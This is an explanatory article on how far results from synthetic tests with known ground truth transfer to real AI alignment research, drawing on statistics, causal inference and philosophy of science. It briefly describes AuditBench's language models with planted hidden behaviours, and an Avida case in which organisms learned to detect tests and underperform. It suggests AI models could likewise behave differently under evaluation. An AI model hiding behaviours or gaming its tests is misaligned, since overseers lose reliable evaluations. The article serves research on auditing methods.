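# When results from synthetic tests with known truth carry over to real AI alignment problems

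## What a synthetic test with known truth is

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Much of the research depends on methods that infer something hidden about a trained system: the features it represents internally, a goal that nobody meant to give it, or the reward that would capture what people want from it. For a deployed language model, nobody can look these answers up. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a key obstacle to improving one family of such methods, because researchers cannot check a method's output against a language model's "true features" without knowing what those features are. Researchers therefore try their methods first on synthetic cases, which they build so that the correct answer is known.

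A synthetic test is an evaluation in which the researcher builds the data or the model, and so knows the right answer, called the ground truth, before the method runs. The data-generating mechanism is the procedure that produces the test data or test model, including its random parts. The target setting is the collection of real cases to which the researcher wants the result to apply. A claim carries over if it holds in the target setting as well as in the test. Some claims from a study may carry over when others do not. For example, "method A beats method B" may hold for real models even if "method A finds 90% of the features" does not.

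The systems in question are mostly large language models, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI models that learn from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating or summarising it. Such a model is a neural network, a set of connected nodes in layers, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and methods that look inside a model mostly read these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on additional data to adapt it to a task or, in many tests, to give it a chosen behaviour. A reward model learns from people's comparisons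 between outputs. The most common form, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), estimates how likely a piece of text is to be the preferred one of a pair, and developers use that score to train another model.

### A simulation study in miniature

Statisticians have long tested their methods this way, in what they call simulation studies. The standard tutorial is *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* by Morris, White and Crowther (2017), which *Statistics in Medicine* published in 2019. They found at least one simulation study in 199 of the 264 research articles in the journal's 2015 volume.

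Suppose the question is whether to estimate the centre of a population by the mean or the median of a sample. A researcher has a computer draw 30 numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, records the mean and the median of the 30, and repeats this 30,000 times. The true centre is 0, because the researcher set it. Write θ for the true value and θ̂ᵢ for the estimate from repetition i. Two scores then follow:

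- bias = the average of (θ̂ᵢ − θ) over all repetitions
- mean squared error = the average of (θ̂ᵢ − θ)² over all repetitions

Both estimators have a bias of about zero because the distribution is symmetric. The means have a standard deviation of about 0.18 around the true value and the medians about 0.22, so the mean has the smaller squared error. Neither bias nor squared error can be calculated for a real dataset, because both formulas contain the true value, θ.

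The researcher then changes one line of the program to draw from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with the same centre and variance as before. The scatter of the means stays at 0.18, but that of the medians drops to a little under 0.15, so the median is now more precise. Both simulations are correct, and someone with 30 real measurements still has to know, or guess, which mechanism their data resemble. The absence of bias carries over from the first simulation to the second because it requires only symmetry, but the mean's advantage over the median does not carry over.

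*Composable Causality* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing methods that infer causes from time series, limits its own results in the same way. It describes them as evidence about how methods behave under a stated mechanism, to be read as "diagnostic rather than confirmatory".

Morris and colleagues plan a simulation study under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. The headings fit alignment tests too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models and had an investigator agent, a language model with tools, search for them.

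| Part | What the researcher settles | Mean or median | *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | What the study should find out | Which estimator comes closer to the centre | Which tools help an agent uncover a hidden behaviour |
| Data-generating mechanisms | How the test cases come about | 30 draws from a normal or a Laplace distribution | Fine-tuning that gives a model one of 14 behaviours, in four training variants: 56 models |
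| Estimands | The quantity that the methods should recover | The centre, 0 | The behaviour planted in each model |
| Methods | The procedures under comparison | Sample mean, sample median | The agent with ordinary chat access alone, or with one of 12 added tools |
| Performance measures | The numbers that express success | Bias, mean squared error | Share of runs in which one of the agent's ten guesses captures the planted behaviour |

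The comparison is inexact in places. Morris and colleagues use "estimand" only for population quantities and "target" for anything else a method might aim at, such as the correct model out of several. A planted behaviour is therefore a target, though calling it an estimand does little harm. The difference in scoring is more serious. Subtraction gives the distance between a sample mean and 0, whereas in *AuditBench* another language model judges whether a guess captures the behaviour, and any errors it makes affect the success rate.

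The repetitions here also differ from the 30,000 above, each of which starts from new data. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools, but there is only one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours and four variants, 56 in all. The 16 runs therefore show how much the agent's results vary by chance on a given model, but not how much they would change if someone trained that model again.

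### From fully synthetic data to real cases

*SynthSAEBench* contains no language model at all. It tests sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate the activations by formula. They draw 16,384 random feature directions dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions, let a random process decide which features fire in each sample and how strongly (the coefficients cᵢ, about 34 of them above zero at a time), and add up the result with a constant b:

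a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know every direction and every firing in their benchmark, so its ground truth is complete. But the formula that generates the data assumes, as sparse autoencoders do, that activations are sums of directions. They therefore present the benchmark as a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. A design that passes may still fail there if real activations have some other form.

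Some tests also can't be run on fully synthetic data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial model to check whether popular quality scores for sparse autoencoders track the autoencoders' true quality. It can check three of the scores this way but not two others, because one requires real natural-language text and the other requires intervening on a real language model.

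A generator can contain only what its designer thought of, so it leaves out influences on real systems that nobody has identified. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) raises this objection to a literature in which 74 of the surveyed papers (84%) used synthetic data, and 30 of those used no other kind.

A semi-synthetic test adds a known component to real data or to a real trained model. Statisticians use a version called Plasmode simulation. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (Sauer, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a promising compromise. The researcher resamples background variables, such as patients' ages and diagnoses, from a real dataset and then generates the outcome from a formula they chose. The background variables keep their complex real-world relations, and the researcher still knows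 how they affect the outcome.

Semi-synthetic tests are weakest in the parts their designers invent. *RealCause* (2020) points out that tests of methods for estimating treatment effects may use real background variables but unrealistic rules for who receives the treatment and what outcome follows. It fits those rules to real data as well, which makes the tests more realistic. The designer still has to make choices, however, and *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (2025) argues that semi-synthetic data are as open to unintended bias as synthetic data. Using more real data is also not always better. Sauer and colleagues note that a quirk of the source dataset, such as a spurious correlation, can slip into resampled data unnoticed, whereas it would be easier to spot in an explicit formula.

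*AuditBench* is semi-synthetic in this sense because it uses a real language model with one planted behaviour. Its ground truth covers only that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks the base model already had, so an agent can find a genuine problem and get no credit for it. They also warn that a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

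The remaining option is to take real cases and label them afterwards by a slower method. In causal inference, a few studies have both a controlled experiment and observational data on the same question, so the experimental result can be used to check methods that use only the observational data. In interpretability, a circuit is the part of a network's computation responsible for a particular behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits that people had already identified in pretrained language models, alongside benchmark circuits whose mechanisms are known.

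Labelled real cases are realistic, but their labels may be wrong because they come from someone's analysis. Barez and colleagues observe that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour, each consistent with the observed causal relationships. If a method's result differs from such a label, either could be wrong, whereas in a synthetic test the error is in the method, provided the construction worked as intended. Labelled real cases are also scarce, and researchers cannot vary them at will to see where a method fails.

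### Internal and external validity

A test has internal validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its result holds elsewhere. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) takes four kinds of validity from the social sciences and uses "internal" more narrowly, only for whether an estimate reflects a genuine causal effect. It treats separately whether the sample was large enough (statistical validity) and whether the experiment captured the intended concept (construct validity). The broader definition given first covers all three, and is closer to the usage in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which counts too few examples or false labels in a benchmark as problems of internal validity.

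Known truth helps with internal validity but does not guarantee it. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features predict the answers to language-model benchmarks, so a high score may not come from the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Synthetic tests have a similar problem with artefacts, which are regularities left by the test's construction that a method can exploit but that the target setting lacks.

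The ground truth can also leak into the method. One pitfall of simulation that Morris and colleagues list is failing to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. *Composable Causality* discloses that it chose the settings of the competing methods by scoring them against the true causal graph, on data held out for this purpose. The reported figures are therefore optimistic, since a user with real data has no true graph to tune against.

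No amount of care inside the test can establish external validity. Running the normal-distribution simulation 30 million times would measure the mean's advantage more precisely, but it would not change the Laplace result. Similarly, König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models alone cannot show whether a finding extends to large ones, which requires further experiments at the larger scale.

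It also matters which setting the researcher wants the results to carry over to. Sauer and colleagues call this the "domain of interest". They consider a simulated mechanism realistic if it reflects any real case. For it to be practically relevant, the spread of values in the simulation should also match the spread among the cases of interest. A simulated trial with 5,000 patients is realistic, but it is a poor guide for a field whose trials enrol 40. They warn that if a study doesn't state its target setting, readers may assume a broader one than the results support.

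The two kinds of validity can be hard to tell apart in practice, because which one is at stake depends on how the researcher words the claim. Researchers who study how language models leak private training data often fine-tune a finished model on the data several times over. This takes less compute than pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model typically sees each example once. Models tend to forget examples they saw early in pre-training, and according to König and colleagues, the fine-tuning substitute overestimates how vulnerable a model is to privacy attacks. They class this as a failure of construct validity, since the experiment tested repeated fine-tuning when the question was about pre-training. But if the researchers had claimed only that repeated fine-tuning makes a model leak, the experiment would have measured the right thing, and the doubt would be about how far the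 result extends to pre-training.

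## Deciding which claim is meant to carry over

A single synthetic result can support several claims, and each needs something different from the target setting. In the simulation with Laplace data, the sample median came closer to the true centre than the sample mean did. A researcher could cite that result for any of these five claims:

| Kind of claim | In the Laplace simulation | What it needs from the target setting |
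|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | An estimator can gain precision by ignoring the exact values of most observations | The conditions behind the result occur in at least some real cases |
| A method can fail | The mean can be much less precise than another simple estimator | Some real cases share the feature that caused the failure |
| Method A beats method B | The median beats the mean | The mix of real cases favours A overall |
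| The effect has a given size | The median has a little under two thirds of the mean's variance | Whatever alters the effect has the same values, or the researcher can adjust for the differences |
| A given mechanism produces the effect | The median wins because the Laplace curve has a sharp peak | The same causal process operates there, and rival explanations fail |

### Possibility and failure

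One clear case proves that something can happen in a synthetic setting. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke 2014) describes such a case from Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment and killed off those with beneficial mutations. The population kept adapting anyway, because the organisms had evolved to detect the test environment's inputs and perform worse in response. So selection against good test performance can produce systems that behave differently under test. For the same thing to happen to an AI model, its training would have to exert a similar pressure and its tests would have to differ detectably from ordinary use, and the Avida result doesn't show how often those conditions hold.

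Sugden (2005), in *Experiments as exhibits and experiments as tests*, calls an experiment used this way an exhibit, meaning a design that reliably induces a surprising regularity. Sugden argues that good practice for exhibits differs from good practice for tests of theories. Someone who wants an exhibit can reasonably search for the set-up that shows the effect most clearly, but the same search would bias an estimate of how large or common the effect is.

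An unrealistic test may be the most useful way to show that a method can fail. Morris and colleagues distinguish simulations that show a method is viable in some setting from simulations that try to break it. To break a method, they recommend even "unrealistically extreme" data-generating mechanisms, which reveal when and how each method fails. The failure matters in practice only if real cases share the feature that caused it, so the researcher also has to identify that feature.

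If someone claims that a method works on all data, one synthetic counterexample refutes the claim, without any evidence from the target setting. Mayo (2008) describes a related view among experimental economists, who often hold that doubts about external validity apply to claimed regularities and hardly at all to tests of theories. Mayo calls the underlying distinction "alleged". It rarely helps with alignment methods, because few people claim that such a method works on all data, and a failure outside a method's stated assumptions doesn't refute the claim that it works when they hold.

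### Which method wins, and by how much

The ranking of the mean and the median can be worked out on paper. For n observations with variance 1, the mean has variance 1/n whatever the shape of the distribution. In large samples, the variance of the median depends on f(0), the height of the density curve at the centre:

variance of the median ≈ 1 / (4n f(0)²)

The normal curve has height 1/√(2π), about 0.399, at its centre. The Laplace curve with the same variance has height 1/√2, about 0.707. For n = 100 this gives:

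| Data | Variance of the mean | Variance of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0100 | π/200 ≈ 0.0157 |
| Laplace | 0.0100 | 1/200 = 0.0050 |

Neither estimator has any bias here, so these variances are also the mean squared errors. Now suppose that a share p of real datasets are Laplace and the rest normal, all with 100 observations and variance 1. The mean has an average squared error of 0.0100 whatever p is. The median has

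(1 − p) × 0.0157 + p × 0.0050 = 0.0157 − 0.0107p

This is below 0.0100 only when p exceeds 0.0057/0.0107, or about 0.53. Choosing the median raises the error by 0.0057 on each normal dataset and lowers it by 0.0050 on each Laplace one, so Laplace datasets have to be slightly more common for the median to have the lower average error. At p = 0.52, the median is the better choice for most datasets, but the mean is still better on average.

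The formula for the median is a large-sample approximation. With exactly 100 observations, the median's variances are nearer 0.0155 and 0.0058, which raises the threshold to about 0.56. The threshold shifts much more if the datasets differ in spread. If the Laplace datasets have variance 4 instead of 1, the median's variance on each of them is 0.0200 lower than the mean's, and the median has the lower average variance once p exceeds about 0.22. A ranking therefore depends on how common each kind of case is and how much each method gains or loses in it.

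Often a rough idea of the mix is enough. Someone who is confident that at least 80% of the datasets are Laplace can choose the median without knowing whether the figure is 80% or 95%. If one method wins under every mechanism that is plausible in the target setting, the mix doesn't matter. Morris and colleagues urge researchers who compare methods to ask whether the data-generating mechanism favours some of them, and how they could check. Testing the median on Laplace data alone, for example, would determine the result in advance.

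Claims about the size of an advantage are more fragile than claims about ranking. On Laplace data, the median beats the mean at both 30 and 100 observations, but the size of its advantage changes. The median's variance is about 0.63 times the mean's at 30 observations and 0.58 times at 100, and the ratio approaches 0.50 as the sample grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), following the philosopher Wendy Parker, similarly says that detailed quantitative predictions about one system may call for stricter standards than inferences about the general behaviour of a class of systems.

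### Why the effect occurs

Either the sharper peak of the Laplace curve or its heavier tails could explain the median's success. The tails are the more familiar explanation, because extreme values pull the mean towards them and barely move the median. A third distribution, with a peak but no tails, separates the two explanations. Half of its values fall evenly within 0.1 of the centre and the other half evenly within about 2.45 of it, so the variance is again 1. By the formula above, the median of 100 observations has a variance of about 0.0004, against 0.0100 for the mean. So when the variance is fixed, the peak is enough to give the median its advantage, and someone who had attributed that advantage to the tails would have wrongly expected the mean to do better here.

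The first simulation could not have revealed this, since both explanations fit its result. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has the same limitation. It places squares of two colours on a chessboard and gives each a preference about its neighbours' colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong and mild preferences for similar neighbours both led to fully segregated boards. We therefore cannot infer how strong the preferences were from a segregated board, or from a real city that resembles one.

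The problem is acute in interpretability, where researchers often look for a circuit that is both faithful (it reproduces the model's behaviour) and minimal (it has no superfluous parts). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits can meet both requirements. Researchers don't know a real model's true mechanism, so they can't compare the circuits with it. To support a claim about mechanism, they need experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results.

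The extra work is useful because researchers who know what causes an effect know where else to expect it. If they know that the peak matters, they can check whether real data have one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites cases in which features found by sparse autoencoders failed to transfer when the data changed. It suggests that features identified without causal grounding may not be robust enough for safety-critical uses.

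### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Researchers can sometimes correct for a known difference between the test and the target setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for one population by combining observations of that population with experimental results from another.

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Write x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for age. The expression do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment, and an asterisk marks the New York population. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

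P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the ages z

The trial gives the effect at each age, and a New York census gives the weights. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If half of Los Angeles and three quarters of New York are older, the average effect is 20 points in Los Angeles and 25 in New York. The calculation with p in the previous example has the same form, with the estimator as x, its squared error as y and the shape of the data as z.

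Now suppose that nobody recorded age. The researchers have only language proficiency, which has no influence on the treatment or the outcome but is related to age. In Los Angeles, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people are highly proficient, so the trial finds an effect of 26 points among the highly proficient and 14 among everyone else. In New York 65% of people are highly proficient, compared with 50% in Los Angeles. Two explanations fit:

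- New York is older. If three quarters of its people are older and proficiency goes with age as it does in Los Angeles, exactly 65% will be highly proficient. The true effect is 25 points.
- The two cities have the same ages, but New Yorkers become proficient earlier in life. The true effect is 20 points.

Reweighting by proficiency gives 0.65 × 26 + 0.35 × 14 = 21.8 points, which is wrong in both cases. A bigger survey of proficiency would not help, since the figure would be 65% under either explanation. An unmeasured difference blocks the transfer by leaving several answers compatible with the available data. Choosing between them requires knowing why the populations differ.

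Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram. The researcher draws an arrow for each causal influence, then adds a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Omitting a marker is a substantive assumption that the mechanism is the same in both. The effect is transportable if the researcher can rewrite it so that every term the markers affect comes from observing the target population, and the experiment supplies only terms they do not affect. If every variable has a marker, the experiment contributes nothing. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) extends the analysis to arbitrary diagrams and gives examples in which transport is impossible.

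The formula also changes if the treatment affects z, as a drug affects a biomarker. For instance, a researcher who compares auditing tools cannot treat the number of questions the agent asks as a fixed background trait, because the tool may change that number.

For *AuditBench*, the benchmark of language models with planted behaviours, one could calculate the agent's success rate for each type of behaviour and weight those rates by how common each type is in real models. Those frequencies are hard to obtain when the behaviours are hidden. Reweighting also assumes that the agent finds a planted behaviour as easily as one of the same type that arose in ordinary training. If it doesn't, the discovery process itself differs between the two settings, and reweighting the types can't correct for that.

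Papers more often list what might go wrong than state what would have to be true for a result to hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. For a synthetic test, stating the assumption is more useful because readers can then check it against the target setting.

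### Failure in an easy case

Many researchers reason that if a method fails in an easy toy case, it will also fail in reality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on this argument when they call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test. The inference is sound if the toy case is at least as easy as the real one in every respect that matters to the method. Looking simple is not enough to show that a case is easy, because simple cases can be hard.

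The median's variance is about three times as large on normal data as on Laplace data (0.0157 against 0.0050), even though normal data look easier because they contain fewer extreme values. The Laplace peak helps by placing more observations close to the centre, which makes the median more precise.

In some toy cases the missing structure makes success impossible. Suppose two microphones each record a different mixture of two voices, and a method has to recover the separate voices. The simplest toy version replaces each voice with independent normal noise of equal variance. Mixing two such signals in the proportions of a geometric rotation produces another pair of independent normal signals with the same variance. The recordings therefore fit infinitely many pairs of sources equally well, and no method can identify the original pair. Real speech is not normally distributed, and independent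 component analysis, a family of methods, uses that fact to separate voices. Language models offer a less clear-cut example. A model may fail to combine two planted facts in a single step without writing out its reasoning, yet succeed with facts from its ordinary training.

One simple control for part of this problem is to check whether another method can succeed on the toy case using only the information the failing method had. If one does, the task is at least solvable. In the voice example no method would pass, and the researcher would learn that the test was at fault. Success by another method does not show that the failing method would also fail on richer data. To check that, the researcher can add the structure they suspect real data has and rerun the test. If the method still fails, the argument is stronger, though it covers only the kinds of structure that someone thought to add.

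It also helps to know why the method failed. If real cases certainly share the cause and nothing in them compensates for it, the toy case does not have to be easier in every other respect for the failure to carry over. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes simplified tasks and small models as valuable controlled testbeds whose insights may not transfer to realistic settings. That caution applies to failures as much as to successes.

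### Whether experiments deserve more trust than simulations

Generating activations from a formula is like running a computer simulation, while planting a behaviour in a real language model is closer to a laboratory experiment. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether experiments deserve more trust than simulations, although it seems natural to trust them more.

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that laboratory experiments in economics support stronger inferences about the world than mathematical models do. An experiment studies real people making decisions, so it consists of the same material as the economy, whereas a model is an artificial world made of something else. Experiments can also produce results that existing theory cannot explain, while a model's results, however surprising, always follow from what the economist put into it. In 1948, for example,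 Edward Chamberlin ran a classroom market in which he gave students prices taken from a supply-and-demand model and let them bargain. The average price was lower and sales were higher than the model predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. He could learn this only because his rules left the students some freedom. Morgan warns that an experimenter who constrains the participants too tightly will only reproduce the model's results.

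Winsberg (2008), in *A tale of two methods*, rejects the general ranking. He imagines two physicists who study jets of gas near black holes, one using a tank of fluid and the other a computer. Neither manipulates a jet of gas, so both need an argument that their stand-in behaves like one. The first can argue that both systems are fluids, and the second that physicists have reliable principles for modelling fluids. Winsberg thinks trust should depend on the quality of this background knowledge, so he would trust a simulation of the solar system based on Newton's laws more than almost any experiment he can imagine. He grants that experiments come first, because scientists rely on modelling principles only after testing them against experiments and observations. For the same reason, a simulation cannot ordinarily test the principles it relies on.

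Parke reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that supports two different inferences. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his group have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria evolving in flasks. The mutation rate rose about a hundredfold in three of them, and researchers inferred that the same process might occur in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference relies on the laboratory and wild bacteria being biologically alike. Cell size in the populations also grew in sudden steps, and the researchers suggested that a similar process might explain bursts of change in the fossil record. Biological likeness matters little for this second inference, which requires only that the ancient populations lived in constant conditions and that beneficial mutations were rare. Parke accepts that a physical sample is often the best starting point when scientists know little about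 the target.

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, turns that concession into a general rule. She compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question, run by equally skilled people with the same background knowledge. She argues that the experiment is better if something unknown helps determine the answer. When Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil, nobody knew how positive charge was distributed inside the atom. The foil scattered the particles according to its actual structure, which anyone writing a simulation would have had to guess. Roush adds that a sample must belong to a kind whose members behave alike in the relevant way, and that this, rather than a shared material, makes it informative. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is the better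 guide to its density.

Winsberg's solar system example is compatible with Roush's rule because the simulation in it omits nothing important. Alignment researchers can seldom build a simulation that complete, because so much about real models is unknown. This favours tests on real trained networks, whose unknown properties can affect the result without anyone having to describe them. The advantage does not extend to planted behaviour, because the designer has chosen how it arises, much as someone simulating the gold-foil experiment would have had to choose the structure of the atom.

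## Building data whose truth is known

Researchers should build test data to suit the claim they want to carry over to real alignment problems. They generate data in four main ways, and know a different part of the truth with each.

| Mechanism | What the researcher knows | What the researcher assumes | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from a parametric model | Everything | The form of the model and all its numbers | Something can happen; a method can fail; a given mechanism produces an effect |
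| Resampling of a real dataset | The dataset's own averages and relations, which become the truth | The dataset resembles the target population | How much a method's results vary on data like these |
| A parametric model fitted to real data | Everything in the fitted model | The form of the model, and that the estimates are close | Which method wins, and by how much, in settings like the source datasets |
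| Real data with a known effect added | The added effect | The form of that effect | Whether a method recovers such an effect among real complications |

A parametric model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as the normal distribution with its mean and variance. The researcher picks the formula and the numbers, and a computer draws data from the model. *SynthSAEBench* creates its artificial activations this way. Parametric models are good for finding out why an effect occurs, because researchers can change one part of the model and keep the rest fixed. They explained the median's advantage this way, using the distribution with a peak but no tails.

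The weakness is that the parameter values need not match real data. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies, 97 of which used parametric models. Of those 97, 27 based their parameter values on data, one did so in part, and 69 did not. Invented values are fine in a study that tries to make a method fail, but a study that recommends a method for practical use needs some reason to think its values are realistic. The most careful study in the review, on meta-analysis (pooling the results of several studies), took its conditions from 14,886 real meta-analyses.

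Resampling generates data without a formula, by drawing rows at random from a real dataset with replacement, so the same patient can appear more than once. The dataset serves as the population. If its average blood pressure is 130, then 130 is the truth, and the researcher can measure how far estimates from the resampled data fall from it. But nobody knows what process produced the original data, so resampling alone can't show whether a method identifies the true causes. Resampling also turns chance differences into true ones, as Morris and colleagues point out. A trial of a useless drug will nearly always show some small difference between the groups, and if the computer resamples from that trial, the difference becomes a true one in the simulated population.

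Researchers can build a semi-synthetic test by adding a known effect to real data. With data from a drug trial, for example, they can shuffle the treatment labels, which breaks any link between the drug and the outcome, and then add 5 points to the outcome of everyone now labelled as treated. The true effect is then exactly 5 points for each of them. But a real drug might add 20 points for some patients and nothing for others, and a method that recovers a constant effect might miss that variation.

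### Taking parameters from real data

The remaining option is to estimate a model's parameters from real data and then draw new data from the fitted model. The researcher still knows the whole truth about the new data, because the fitted model generated it. Sauer and colleagues ran two simulations to find out how much difference fitting to real data makes.

Sauer and colleagues compared four statistical tests for trials whose outcome falls into one of seven ordered categories. They made up four sets of outcome probabilities and took 15 more from trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The real trials mostly had smaller differences between treatments, so the tests tended to detect a difference less often than under the invented values. The gaps between the tests also changed. In small samples, the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test were further behind the best test under the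 invented values than under the real ones. In large samples, the other two tests were further behind under the real values. Some of the 15 trials may have involved treatments that did nothing, and Sauer and colleagues deliberately kept them, so the contrast may be larger than it would be among effective treatments.

The other simulation extended a 2020 study by Baik, Yoon and Nam of methods that look for genes whose activity differs between two groups. That study took its gene-level parameters from a single kidney cancer dataset. Sauer and colleagues reran 11 of the methods with parameters from that dataset and 13 other cancer datasets. The median dispersion, a measure of how erratically gene activity varies between samples, ranged from 0.161 to 0.451 across the datasets, and the kidney dataset was near the bottom at 0.174. Every method did worse as dispersion rose, so the kidney data alone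 had made them all look better than they would on most of the other cancers. But the methods that led on the kidney data mostly stayed near the top, while the order of the weaker ones changed more. The ranking of the top methods therefore carried over to the other cancers better than their measured accuracy did.

Sauer and colleagues also describe several limits of the approach:

- **Circularity.** Someone has to estimate the parameters with some method, and if that method is also one of the competitors, it may have an unfair advantage. They suggest applying all the competing methods and combining the estimates.
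- **No true zeros.** Estimates for two groups almost always differ slightly, so the fitted model nearly always contains an effect even if the real treatment has none. A researcher can use a significance test to decide which effects to set to zero, but this adds another debatable choice.
- **Wrong form.** If survival times are far from an exponential curve, the parameters of a fitted exponential curve say little about the real process.
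- **Few datasets.** Most studies of this kind use one or two datasets and seldom justify the choice. Sauer and colleagues consider that too few, and recommend selecting datasets from a named database by explicit criteria. Even then, published data may over-represent large effects.

### Varying several conditions at once

A simulation usually covers several conditions, such as different sample sizes or effect sizes. In a factorial design, the researcher runs every combination of them. The researcher can instead start from a base case and change one factor at a time. This requires fewer runs but can hide an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

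Suppose a method estimates a treatment's effect by simply comparing the average outcomes of treated and untreated people. Age adds b points to the outcome per decade, and the treated group is d decades older on average. The bias of the method is then b × d:

| | Groups of the same age (d = 0) | Treated group a decade older (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Age has no effect (b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Age adds 2 points per decade (b = 2) | 0 | 2 |

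The method fails only in the fourth cell, where both factors are changed. A researcher who starts at the top left and changes one factor at a time never tests that cell, finds no bias in the other three, and wrongly concludes that neither factor matters.

Morris and colleagues recommend factorial designs for this reason, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six factors with four levels each make 4,096. If that takes too long to run, they suggest three ways to run fewer, though they found none of them in use in their review. The first is to look for interactions only among factors that matter on their own. This would fail in the example, where a base case of zero hides the effects of both factors. They think a researcher is unlikely to choose such a base case by chance, but zero is a natural starting value. The second is to use the one-at-a-time results to predict an untested combination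 and then run it. In the example, the prediction would be 0 and the result 2, which would expose the problem. The third, which they prefer, is a fractional factorial design, a subset of combinations chosen so that the researcher can still separate the most important effects.

Factorial designs are awkward to use with parameters from real data because, as Sauer and colleagues warn, values can be plausible individually but not together. If 15 datasets each supply values for three parameters, crossing the values gives 15³ = 3,375 combinations, only 15 of which came from a real dataset. Keeping each dataset's values together avoids implausible combinations but makes it harder to tell which parameter caused a difference in performance. It is therefore better to keep the values together when testing which method wins in the target setting, and to cross them when testing why it wins.

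### When the construction reveals the answer

Even a well-designed set of conditions can contain an artefact that makes the task too easy. The best-studied example comes from causal discovery, the task of inferring from data a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Researchers mostly test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a weight, and calculate each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise.

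Take a chain of three variables in which every weight is 1.5 and every noise term N has variance 1:

X₁ = N₁
X₂ = 1.5X₁ + N₂
X₃ = 1.5X₂ + N₃

Each step multiplies the variance by 1.5² = 2.25 and adds 1:

- Var(X₁) = 1
- Var(X₂) = 2.25 × 1 + 1 = 3.25
- Var(X₃) = 2.25 × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers their causal order. Regressing each variable on those before it then identifies the arrows. With enough data, X₃ gets a coefficient of 1.5 on X₂ and 0 on X₁, which gives the correct graph.

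*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) calls this pattern varsortability and defines it as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the chain above, and 0.5 means that variance gives no information about causal order. In the paper's simulations, which used typical weights and random graphs, varsortability averaged more than 0.94. In a real dataset on protein signalling, it was 0.57. Variance also depends on units. If someone records X₃ in units ten times as large, its variance drops to 0.08 and it moves from last to first in the ordering by variance, although the causes are the same.

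They then ran leading algorithms on raw data and on standardised data, in which every variable has variance 1. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM, which adjust the weights of all possible arrows together to fit the data, did very well on raw data and far worse on standardised data. The simple sort-and-regress procedure matched them on raw data. A second version of GOLEM, which allows the noise to differ between variables, did better on standardised data. The algorithms showed no such consistent pattern on the protein data.

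The algorithms that suffered most all rely on squared error, which can reveal an arrow's direction through the variances, as in the first two variables of the chain. If the model's arrow runs correctly from X₁ to X₂, it leaves all of X₁ unexplained (variance 1) and the noise in X₂ (variance 1), a total of 2. If the arrow is reversed, it leaves all of X₂ unexplained (3.25) and 0.31 of X₁, a total of 3.56. Minimising squared error therefore picks the right direction. After standardising, the total is 1.31 either way, so squared error no longer favours either direction. With many variables the search is more complicated, and Reisach and colleagues only conjecture how its first steps exploit the variances.

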